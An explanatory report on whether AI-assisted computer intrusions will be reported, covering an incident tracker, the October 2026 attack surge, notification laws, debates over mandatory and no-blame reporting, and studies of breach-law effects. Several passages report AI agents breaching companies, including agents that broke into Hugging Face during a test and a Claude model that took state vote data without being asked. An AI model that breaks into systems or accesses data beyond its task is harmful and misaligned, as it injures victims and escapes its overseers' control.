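# Will organizations report intrusions carried out with AI assistance?

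## AI-assisted intrusions and the duties to report them

An intrusion is unauthorized access to an organization's computer systems or data. It is AI-assisted when an AI model did part or all of the technical work, whether or not a person directed it. Outsiders normally learn of an intrusion only from the organization whose systems the attacker entered (the victim), the company that built the model (the AI developer), or a third party such as a security firm. Most large economies have notification laws, which require victims to tell affected people, investors or an authority about some incidents. Lawmakers drafted the main ones before AI models could break into computer systems by themselves, and an attacker's use of AI does not create a duty to report under any of them.

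### From coding help to attacks that run themselves

In the mildest AI-assisted attacks, a person carries out the attack and asks a chatbot for a piece of code. In the most extreme, a person picks the targets and leaves the rest to an agent, a model that can operate other software and pursue a long task without supervision. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public tracker, grades published attacks on this scale. Its 289 entries run from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks together made up none of the 27 entries for 2024, 13 of the 80 for 2025, and 79 of the 177 for 2026 so far.

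The tracker covers more than intrusions as defined above. Miessler (2026), who built it, says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that it covers cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. Its entries include deepfake fraud. Using a cloned voice to persuade an employee to wire money is a crime, but it is an intrusion only if the caller also gets into a system.

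A hacking campaign that began on 25 September 2026 was nearly autonomous. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that a hacker sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and then had no further work to do. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker paid about $5,000 to use models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or roughly $50 per company breached.

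Some cases have no outside attacker because an AI company's own agent accesses data without being asked to. These can be hard to classify. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a Claude model working on an internal statistics project had taken vote-count data from a Georgia state website without anyone asking it to. Anthropic first said that the model had bypassed a paywall, which would probably make the episode an intrusion. About a day later, Georgia's secretary of state's office said Anthropic had confirmed that the model bypassed no paywall and used the state's public data hub (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). On that account, no access controls failed and the episode does not count as an intrusion.

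### The attacks of October 2026

Security specialists call October 2026 "Black October". The broadest evidence on it is a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported sharp rises in breaches, many between 30% and 100% over the same month of 2025 or over the rest of 2026. Kroll reported 72% more incidents and Booz Allen Hamilton 27% more. Cisco's October volume was more than double its average for the year. The Israeli firm Sygnia reported three times as many attacks as a year earlier, and on 29 October alone it turned away as many victims as in the whole first half of 2026.

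Sophos and Huntress, though, saw no change in incident numbers from the previous October. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its vice president Christiaan Beek said the number of severe incidents had stayed level, and he was wary of the idea that AI-equipped hackers were overwhelming defenders. Some firms counted incidents while others counted calls for help, and they used different baselines. The firms also sell protection against the attacks they were describing. A real surge in October is still the most likely explanation, since so many competitors reported one independently, but its size is very uncertain.

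It is even harder to say how much of the surge came from AI. The figures the firms gave Reuters do not separate AI-assisted intrusions from the rest. Lake notes that human error caused some of the month's incidents. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, lists cyberattacks on the University of New Mexico Hospital and on University Hospitals in Cleveland as part of a rise in AI incidents in health care, but gives no detail about what AI did in either. There is better evidence of AI use in the attack on GMO Internet, a Japanese company whose attackers demanded a $50 million ransom. A security team found signs that the hackers had misused an AI tool made for penetration testing, the authorized probing of a client's defenses.

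### Why the number matters

AI developers and government institutes test models' hacking skill in exercises before release, but only real incidents can show how often attackers succeed with a model against organizations that are defending themselves, and how much damage follows. If AI is mostly increasing the number of small break-ins, which would be consistent with Rapid7's figures, the sensible response is faster patching and more responders. A rise in severe intrusions that no human team could have carried out would be a much stronger reason to restrict the models.

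A reliable count of intrusions by type of model would help settle the argument over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that such models could bring widespread and devastating cyberattacks. Others reply that they help defenders more. Forlini gives the supporting example of Hugging Face, an AI company that an AI agent attacked in July 2026. A closed model refused to help with the defense, and the company turned to an open Chinese one. The public tracker can't provide a reliable count, because 170 of its 289 entries name no model.

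An incomplete tally can still be useful if the missing share stays about the same from year to year. Here the share is probably changing, because investigators are learning what AI-driven attacks look like and journalists have started asking about them. The tracker's entries rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in less than eleven months of 2026, which could reflect more attacks, more attention, or both. According to the tracker's own description, the numbers show "what got noticed and written up".

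### Who can know, and what each of them sees

The victim usually knows the most about the damage. Its staff can tell which systems failed, what data left and what the recovery cost, if they notice the intrusion and have kept their logs. They usually can't tell which machine the commands came from, or whether a person or a model was writing them. Investigators hired by the victim see the same evidence, but they have more experience and can compare it with what they found at other clients. However, they generally work under confidentiality terms, and in October 2026 many victims could not get an investigator. Insurers learn of incidents through claims, so they have good figures on cost but no information about organizations without a policy.

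The AI developer sees nearly the opposite of what the victim sees. It can read the attacker's requests to the model, which may immediately show whether and how AI was used, but it often cannot tell whether the attack worked. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is nearly three times the number of entries in the public tracker. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one attacker may open several accounts and many banned users may never have broken into anything, but they suggest that developers have much more on file than the public record contains. Nobody has such records when attackers run open-weight models on their own hardware.

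Companies that scan the internet or carry its traffic can see attackers' servers and attempted attacks, but rarely what happens after an attempt succeeds. In October 2026, for example, researchers found flaws in the programming language PHP with AI's help. Casovan cites the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, as saying that the company saw thousands of attempts to use the flaws on its network in the ten hours before they were announced, and millions soon after. Lake reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 21 October that it had not yet seen exploitation, and listed the flaws as under active attack five days later. Both statements can be true, since an attempt is not a break-in, but someone relying only on Cloudflare would have had a different picture of that week from someone relying only on CISA.

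Police and intelligence agencies can seize servers, question suspects and intercept communications, so in a few cases they know more than anyone else, but they keep much of it secret to protect a prosecution or a source. Criminals also publicize intrusions. Casovan cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers named 455 legal organizations on sites for posting hacked material, up 39% in a year. Some of these announcements are false, so they need to be read with care. In *Thought for the week*, the data-security lawyer Hengesbaugh describes extortionists who offer a company samples of its supposedly stolen files that turn out to belong to someone else or appear to be AI-generated.

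### From an attack to a data point

For an AI-assisted intrusion to show up in a statistic, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone detects the intrusion.
2. The victim or its investigators recognize that AI did some of the work.
3. Someone who knows decides to report it.
4. The reporting form captures the fact that AI was involved.
5. The body that receives the report pools it with others and publishes the result.

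Cases drop out at every step. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 AI-assisted intrusions take place in a year. Victims detect 700, and they or their investigators identify the use of AI in 200. Victims report 100 of those 200, 40 of the reports mention AI, and the authorities publish 20 of those 40. The recognition rate, the share of all AI-assisted intrusions that victims or their investigators identify as such, is then 20%. The reporting rate, the share that reaches a given authority or public record, is 10% for the authorities and 2% for a published count of AI-assisted intrusions.

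If investigators improve and recognize 400 cases the next year instead of 200, with everything else in proportion, the published number doubles to 40 even though attackers did nothing different.

Victims may also report some of the 500 detected but unrecognized cases as ordinary intrusions. Those cases are missing from the count of AI-assisted intrusions, but they are not part of the dark figure, which is the number of incidents that appear in no record. The distinction matters because investigators can later correct a mislabeled report if the victim kept the evidence.

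Several steps came under strain at once in October 2026. A victim that cannot hire investigators is less likely to learn how the attacker worked, and so to recognize AI's part in the attack. The decision to report also came under pressure, though less obviously. Hengesbaugh advises companies to double-check the facts before sending privacy notices, and suggests that they reconsider contracts that require suppliers to warn them very early. He also argues that an incident investors would have thought important a few years ago "might no longer reach those quantitative and qualitative standards today", because attacks have become so common. Each piece of advice is reasonable for a company with an overworked security team. But if many listed companies apply his argument about what matters to investors, a surge in attacks will lower the share of attacks they disclose, and their filings will understate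 the surge.

A clerk can count only what the reporting form records. The form CISA revised in November 2026, for example, sorts incidents into malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. Publication is the weakest step, since two or more publishers describe only 57 of the tracker's 289 entries. Another 201 rely on a single independent publisher, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database.

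### What victims must report

The table sets out the main legal duties on victims. AI developers have separate duties, under newer laws.

| Duty | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Affected residents; in many states also the attorney general | Someone acquires, or in some states merely accesses, certain kinds of personal data | Varies: "without unreasonable delay" or a fixed limit, often 30 to 60 days | In force in all 50 states |
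| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for listed companies | Investors, through a public filing | The company determines that the incident is material | Four business days after that determination | In force since December 2023 |
| US health-data rules (HIPAA) | Patients and the federal health department; for large breaches also the media | Breach of unsecured health information | At most 60 days from discovery; yearly to the department for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people | In force |
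| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | CISA | A serious incident at a covered organization, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | Not yet in force; final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk to them is high | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the authority; "without undue delay" to people | In force since 2018; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed 96 hours and a higher threshold |
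| EU's second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) | National response team or regulator | Significant incident at an organization in a listed sector | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report within a month of the notification | Applies through national laws, due in October 2024; many states were late |
| UK Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations | The sector's regulator | Incident with a serious effect on an essential or digital service | 72 hours | In force since 2018; a bill introduced in November 2025 provides for a first notice in 24 hours |
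| India's 2022 cybersecurity directions | The national response team, CERT-In | Any incident on a long list, which includes unauthorized access | Six hours from noticing | In force since June 2022 |

Nearly all of the reporting deadlines, which look strict (India's especially), start only when the victim learns or decides something, so an intrusion that nobody notices doesn't trigger them. The SEC's deadline gives companies the most discretion, because the four days begin when the company itself concludes that the incident is material.

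The triggers also leave gaps. The state laws and the GDPR require a report when personal data is affected, HIPAA when patient records are, and the British rules usually when an important service is disrupted. Deere and Cummins are listed companies, so they would have to report a break-in that touched no personal data to the SEC only if they judged it material. An unlisted American manufacturer that lost only its designs in the same campaign might not have to report the theft to any authority. India's list comes closest to covering every intrusion as defined here.

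CIRCIA would fill much of the American gap. Congress passed it in 2022 and left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the proposed rule would apply to organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that are too big to count as small businesses or that meet criteria specific to their sector. These organizations would have to report any incident that causes substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of their systems or data; a serious effect on safety and resilience; significant disruption of operations; or significant compromise through a third party. A security executive interviewed in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) said the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations.

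The 72 hours would start when the organization reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred, according to Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The final text was not public when CISA sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. By then the agency had missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and targets of May and September 2026. Fein and colleagues say that the review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until about 30 December. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found the rule still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though everyone else may do so voluntarily.

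Industry's main complaints are about volume and duplication. At CISA's public meetings in June 2026, some participants said that the proposed definition of an incident would bring the agency too many low-value reports. Others wanted one report to satisfy several authorities. The act exempts an organization that has already given another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule, provided that the agency has an agreement to share it with CISA, but the proposed rule named no existing duty that would qualify. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. More requirements are coming, including a 72-hour rule for government contractors that was close to completion in October, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors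 handling sensitive data*. Because of this overlap, one attack may appear in several agencies' files under different descriptions, and a count of intrusions that adds the files together will include it more than once.

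## The main views on whether the reports will come

Officials, academics and lobbyists disagree about whether legal duties like these will get organizations to report. Most formed their views in earlier debates about ordinary hacking, and only some have written about AI. Supporters of a legal duty think it will work where requests for voluntary reports have failed. Researchers who study corporate disclosure expect organizations to hide what they can. Some security analysts think victims couldn't report AI's role even if they wanted to. Critics of the existing rules complain that governments collect reports without deciding what to do with them. Admirers of aviation safety think people report when they don't fear punishment.

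### The case for a legal duty

P'ng (2025), in *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace*, gives one of the fullest arguments for mandatory reporting. A victim that reports voluntarily gains only some goodwill and perhaps help from the FBI, which cannot promise to take up every case. Other organizations may gain much more, because attackers tend to go after many targets. In one case P'ng describes, a report allowed the FBI to investigate an attacker's servers, identify the attacker's next targets, and warn them in time to protect their data. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore report too rarely, and P'ng doubts that any acceptable reward could change that.

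P'ng compares the problem to infectious disease. American health practitioners must report certain diseases to state or local authorities, whether or not the report helps the patient, because the disease can spread. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor reports someone else's illness and has little to fear from doing so, whereas a company that reports an intrusion may be exposing its own poor security. But P'ng expects that a general duty to report would reduce the stigma, since a report would no longer single a company out.

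Jen Easterly, who led CISA when Congress passed CIRCIA, called the act a "game-changer". P'ng thinks it is too narrow and would extend the duty to every organization, public or private, of any size or sector. Even an unlisted manufacturer that lost only its designs would then have to report the theft. P'ng would also send every report to the FBI and CISA at the same time. Supporters of mandatory reporting disagreed about this in 2022, when Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, complained that the bill left the FBI "on the sidelines". Broad duties also have some support outside the security agencies. In a British government consultation on ransomware reporting in early 2025, 63% of respondents favored a duty on all organizations and individuals.

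Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make a similar case about AI developers, which know far more about their models than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. A company that volunteers information can also draw more scrutiny than a less cooperative rival. Arnold and Llerena wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. On their reading, state law may not have obliged OpenAI to report the intrusion. They want a duty that covers more events but asks less of a company during an emergency. The company could send a brief notice at first, give a full account once the danger had passed, and cover less urgent matters in periodic reports.

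Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also suggests that Congress could set up a reporting regime, but blames the recent failures on faulty test environments rather than on models outsmarting the people in charge of them. The federal government has gone partway toward requiring reports. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. But the incident practices that three federal agencies published the same month are voluntary.

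### The case for expecting concealment

The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne see strong pressure on companies not to report. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), they point out that investors can't discover most cyberattacks on their own, and that lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Companies that stay silent usually say the attack was immaterial, but Amir, Levi and Livne think they are probably trying to avoid lawsuits.

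Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing an intrusion would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that hiding it and getting caught would cost $30 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, hiding the intrusion costs $3 million on average. Hiding it is cheaper than disclosing it until the chance of getting caught reaches one in three. A government could raise the penalty, but if the chance stayed at 10%, the total cost of getting caught would have to exceed $100 million before disclosure became cheaper. Enforcement is also difficult because a regulator who finds an unreported intrusion often can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it.

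Investors don't punish silence by assuming the worst about every company that keeps quiet, because most silent companies have had no serious attack, or don't know of one, and a victim can pass for one of them. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye set out this logic in 1985 for bad news in general. As attacks become more common in a year like 2026, investors have more reason to suspect a silent company, so silence protects it less and more victims should come forward. Hengesbaugh argues that attacks may now be too common to count as important to investors, which would have the opposite effect.

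Amir, Levi and Livne tested the theory on listed companies and concluded that the companies hid their more severe attacks. The theory applies best to public disclosure. A confidential report to CISA is much less likely to provoke a lawsuit, so a company might make one and still tell its investors nothing. Victims also have little motive under the theory to hide AI's role. A company that has already admitted to an intrusion may be glad to mention AI, since customers might forgive a failure to stop a new kind of attacker more easily than a failure to install updates.

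### What victims can't tell anyone

Even victims willing to report an intrusion can't report that it was AI-assisted if they don't know AI was involved. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, argue that the US government has "no systematic way" to identify whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Their main example is a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Chinese attackers used its coding tool against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign because the attackers used its own service, which its staff monitor for abuse.

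Egan and Nie expect the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to be less visible. Anthropic can't see what attackers do with another company's model. Attacks that use open-weight models are especially hard to see, because the leading models come mostly from China, and the US government can't cooperate with their developers as it does with American developers.

Egan and Nie also doubt that quick notification will produce much understanding. In 2016 Australia's first online census crashed within hours, and officials speculated that a foreign government was behind it. Months of investigation showed that poor implementation had left the system open to an amateur attack. Officials filling in a form in the first 72 hours might well have named the wrong culprit. Egan and Nie support CIRCIA but regard finding out how an attack worked as a separate job, and propose an AI Security Review Board to do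 it.

If they are right, the missing fact has to come from AI developers or from experienced investigators, who were already scarce in October 2026. A board that examines incidents thoroughly can take only a few, so it could show how AI-driven attacks work but not how many there are.

### Reports without a purpose

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) thinks governments are adding reporting duties before they know what they want to learn. A federal review found 22 agencies with incident-reporting requirements, using 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three accept or recognize another agency's form. P'ng, citing the same review, counts 45 separate federal requirements. State breach laws and foreign rules add to these.

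Officials have tried to harmonize the reporting requirements, but Healey argues that they will never succeed until governments understand what information they need. Governments should ask what action or decision each report should lead to. The answer determines how soon the report has to arrive and which questions belong on the form.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework Global Edition* (2023) lists possible purposes for incident reporting, including warning similar organizations, responding to the attack, and identifying trends. These purposes call for quite different reports. To issue a warning, an agency needs a few technical details within hours, even if some turn out to be wrong. To help with the response, it needs to know which systems are down and whom to call. To identify trends, it can wait months, but it needs answers to the same questions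 about every incident.

A count of AI-assisted intrusions measures a trend. Few victims will know within 72 hours whether a model was writing the attacker's commands. A deadline that short suits warnings, but victims will guess or leave questions about AI blank, so the agency will need to ask again later to get better answers. CISA's revised form is meant partly to track trends. Mascellino reports that the agency expects better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate, and that the form now describes attackers' behavior in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework. CISA did not say in its announcement whether it would use the form under CIRCIA.

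The purpose of reporting AI incidents is also unclear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what people should report when someone attacks an AI agent, and concluded that the precise goal of incident reporting "remains undefined". A report might help others reproduce the incident, provide evidence for a court, support an audit or identify a new attacker. Evidence for a court may have to meet legal standards that don't matter for reproducing the incident, and a very detailed report can expose private data or trade secrets. The paper covers attacks on agents rather than attacks by them, but Pustozerova and colleagues think their scheme for describing an agent could also be used for incidents that the AI caused.

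Business groups share much of Healey's frustration, but they tend to ask for fewer and narrower reporting duties. According to Wiley Rein's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies objected to how many organizations CISA's proposed rule would cover and to the sensitive information it would collect. The software industry association BSA, in *10 Principles for Cyber Incident Reporting Harmonization Around the Globe* (2025), wants governments to prioritize incidents of national or international significance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says early-warning rules should leave victims free to put all their resources into containing the damage.

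These groups would benefit from lighter regulation whatever its effect on knowledge. Still, the duplication is real, since the figures Healey uses come from the government's own review. Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reports that representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors also told Congress's audit office that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much more difficult. But if AI mostly helps attackers carry out more small break-ins, a threshold high enough to cover only nationally significant incidents would miss nearly all of the increase.

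Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, has tried to reassure the critics. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), he said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that fixing the overlap matters less now that AI can do much of the compliance work. That may be true of the cost to companies, but it doesn't answer Healey's objection, because a report that no official uses is useless even if software fills it in for free. Easier reporting could even make things worse by sending agencies more text than they can read.

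### Reporting when it is safe

Advocates of no-blame reporting want to protect those who report honestly from punishment for what they report. Their usual model is aviation. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A separate board investigates crashes to find the causes, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

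A workshop report from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, explores how to adapt this to computer security. It describes independent, reliable investigations as rare in the field, with few trustworthy records of what happened and little incentive to compile them. Even good data can be lost when web links stop working. The report recommends that any investigations board publish as much of its findings as is practical.

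Some advocates of protection want reporting to be mandatory. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* (2021) proposed requiring companies to report significant breaches "without fear of punishment". Officials would remove identifying details from the reports and share them widely within the government in real time.

Organizations that report voluntarily to CISA can already have the information shielded from public disclosure, and the 2015 information-sharing act protects companies from liability when they pass on threat information. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups cited the threat from AI when they asked Congress in November to renew the act before it expired in December. But the act mainly covers technical signs of an attack, such as an attacker's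 server addresses, and a company can share those without admitting that anyone got in. Business support for the act is therefore weak evidence of how many victims would report an intrusion.

Part of the fear may rest on a misunderstanding. *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* (Starks, 2026) reports that Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, thinks companies are mistaken about what the bureau does with the data it collects. If he is right, a clear explanation might bring in some reports without a new law. It would do less to persuade companies that don't report because they feel they get nothing back, another reason P'ng lists.

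The hard question for this approach is how far the protection should go. Under CIRCIA, regulators can't base enforcement on information they obtained solely from a report, and nobody can sue a company for having submitted one, but the company remains liable for the intrusion itself. P'ng accepts that wider immunity might bring in more reports, but objects that it would also excuse negligent security. P'ng would keep both the duty to report and the protection for reports, and would be lenient with small organizations, using subpoenas and lawsuits mainly against large companies and critical infrastructure. P'ng cites Easterly's remark that CISA's job was to help victims and not to "stab the wounded".

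### How far the views are compatible

The views concern different steps between an attack and its inclusion in statistics. Egan and Nie worry about whether AI's role will be recognized. Healey criticizes the reporting forms and what agencies do with them. The arguments over mandates, concealment and protection concern the victim's or developer's decision to report.

Because cases drop out at every step, improving one step has a limited effect. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 AI-assisted intrusions, victims detect 700, know that AI was involved in 200 and report 100, and authorities publish 20.

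| Change, with the other shares as before | Published count |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Victims report every case in which they know AI was used | 40 |
| Victims or investigators recognize AI in every detected case | 70 |
| Every report of a recognized case mentions AI, and authorities publish them all | 100 |

The ranking depends entirely on the made-up figures, but the example shows how someone can believe a legal duty would work perfectly and still expect the public count to be far too low.

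Many of these writers hold more than one of the views. Amir, Levi and Livne, who expect concealment, suggest that regulators consider tighter disclosure rules. Egan and Nie want Congress to renew the 2015 act's protections for the long term. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine their reports and remove company names. They also think companies should report whatever is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, which is close to the kind of purpose Healey asks for.

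A promise of confidentiality may persuade a victim to report an intrusion, but outsiders can't learn from a report that stays inside an agency. P'ng suggests that the government publish anonymized findings. Researchers could then count the reported cases, but they couldn't check whether AI really did the work in a particular case.

### The points in dispute

The disagreements that evidence could help settle come down to six questions.

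1. Do legal duties raise disclosure? Supporters of a mandate expect a clear rise once a law takes effect. If Amir, Levi and Livne are right about incentives, a weakly enforced law will mostly bring out intrusions that were likely to become public anyway.
2. How much is hidden? If authorities already hear about most serious intrusions, a new duty will add mainly paperwork. If they hear about one in ten, even a badly designed duty could teach them a lot.
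3. What drives concealment? Confidential reporting should help if victims are afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity. It will do little for a company that doesn't know which agency to call or sees no benefit in calling.
4. Can victims see AI's part in an attack? If they can, with good logs and some training, an extra question on the form might be enough. Otherwise more reports from victims will improve the count of intrusions but not the count of AI-assisted ones.
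5. Will AI developers tell? A developer that bans a hacker and publishes the case can look vigilant. One whose own agent breaks into another company has a failure to explain, so openness about the first kind of case is weak evidence of openness about the second.
6. Does protection work better than punishment? Penalties make silence more expensive and protection makes reporting cheaper, so in theory either could work. In practice a penalty depends on someone discovering the silence, and protection depends on victims trusting the agency that offers it.

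## Whether notification laws increase disclosure

Notification laws very probably increase the number of incidents reported, but nobody has measured how much they raise the reporting rate. Most researchers have studied whether the laws reduce identity theft or prevent breaches, and a law could do either without making organizations more likely to disclose an intrusion. A few have compared official reports with other lists of attacks and found large gaps, though victims probably had no legal duty to report some of the missing incidents.

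### Why a rising count proves little

The number of recorded incidents is the number that occur multiplied by the reporting rate. Suppose a state has 1,000 breaches a year and victims report 10% of them, so 100 are recorded. If a new law doubles the reporting rate, the recorded number rises to 200, but it would also rise to 200 if breaches doubled and the reporting rate stayed the same. A law might also push companies to improve their security. If it halved the number of breaches and doubled the reporting rate, the recorded number would still be 100, and the law would seem to have had no effect.

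Recorded breaches in the United States rose between 2002 and 2009, when nearly every state adopted a notification law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, pointed out that the laws themselves would raise the number of recorded breaches, because companies that had kept quiet now had to disclose. They decided that counting breaches was "unlikely to provide useful results" and measured identity theft instead.

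Notifications can also fall while attacks continue. *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem* reports that notifications to the country's privacy regulator dropped 16% in one six-month period, partly because some organizations hit by ransomware found a "lack of evidence" that the attackers had seen or copied any data and concluded that they had nothing to report. When reporting depends on such evidence, a victim with poor logs has less to disclose.

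### How researchers isolate the effect of a law

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted a law with the change in a similar place that did not. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, illustrates it with two American states. In Colorado, which adopted a law, reports of identity theft fell by 3.5 per 100,000 residents, from 92.5 in 2006 to 89 in 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose by 4.5, from 83 to 87.5. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these changes, or 8 fewer reports per 100,000.

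The estimate is right only if Colorado's rate would also have risen by 4.5 without the law. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two states' rates changed by similar amounts in earlier years. They also pool many states, since any two states could differ for reasons other than the law.

Comparing American states with and without breach laws is also difficult because the laws apply according to where customers live. A national retailer that has to notify its customers in Colorado may decide to notify those in New Mexico as well, or may improve its security everywhere. New Mexico then gets some of the benefit of Colorado's law, so the comparison understates the law's effect.

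### Effects on identity theft and breaches

Romanosky and colleagues analyzed identity theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. They controlled for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and related credit laws. In the published paper, they estimated that notification laws reduced identity theft by about 6.1% on average. An earlier draft put the figure at 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. When they measured identity theft per head in that draft, the effect shrank to about 4% and was only marginally significant. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than lenient ones.

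This measure also depends on whether people report what happened to them. Someone who gets a letter about a breach may watch their bank account more closely and be more likely to complain to the FTC, which would hide some of a law's benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers in each state, and their result held up.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, counted breaches from 2005 to 2019 using a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian nonprofit. Neither the number of breaches nor the number of records exposed changed significantly after states adopted laws. They also reexamined the FTC's data and found that identity theft fell from 2005 to 2010, much as Romanosky and colleagues had found. Over the full 15 years they found no significant change,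 and they concluded that the laws had failed.

Their breach count has the problem that led Romanosky and colleagues to avoid such counts. It includes only breaches that somebody made known, so better security would lower it while greater openness would raise it, and the two effects would cancel out. Still, if the laws had greatly increased public disclosure without changing security, recorded breaches should have jumped. They did not, so either the laws added little to the public record or they prevented about as many breaches as they exposed.

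Researchers who compared individual firms, rather than whole states, have found a significant drop in breaches after the laws took effect. The firms covered by the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls, which makes it more plausible that their security improved. But some of the drop in known breaches could still be due to firms keeping breaches secret.

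Kesari separated the laws into their provisions and used a different method, synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, this method constructs a weighted average of states that did not, with weights chosen so that its identity theft rate tracks the adopting state's in the years before adoption. Any later gap between the two rates is the estimated effect of the provision.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
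|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify affected people | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator, usually the attorney general | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Law covers encrypted data if the thief also has the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The rise in the last row is surprising, since companies in those states have less discretion not to disclose. Kesari considers whether the extra letters simply made more people aware of identity theft and so led to more complaints. If so, the provision did increase disclosure, and the apparent harm comes from using complaints to measure identity theft. Kesari doubts this, because the basic duty to notify also produces letters, yet complaints fell under it.

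The figure for state regulators offers some support for laws like CIRCIA, under which victims report to an authority. But Kesari's method can't show why reporting to regulators works. Regulators may investigate, or companies may take more care when they know an official will read the report. The FTC data also covers only about twenty years, which is short for synthetic control.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested the theory behind the laws, which is that companies will improve their security because they fear losing customers after a disclosure. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that criminals had stolen card details from Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, which later put the number of cards at 56 million. Hydari and colleagues compared debit card sales over 20 weeks at 188 Home Depot stores that had a branch of its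 main rival, Lowe's, within three miles and 114 that did not. They reasoned that angry customers could easily switch only if a Lowe's was nearby. They found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

The result is weaker than the title suggests. The estimate for sales is compatible with a fall of about 15%, while the estimate for the number of visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5%. The method would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally, and the study covers only one breach at one company. If the finding holds more widely, companies have less reason to prevent breaches for the sake of their sales, but also less reason to hide them, though they would still have to worry about lawsuits.

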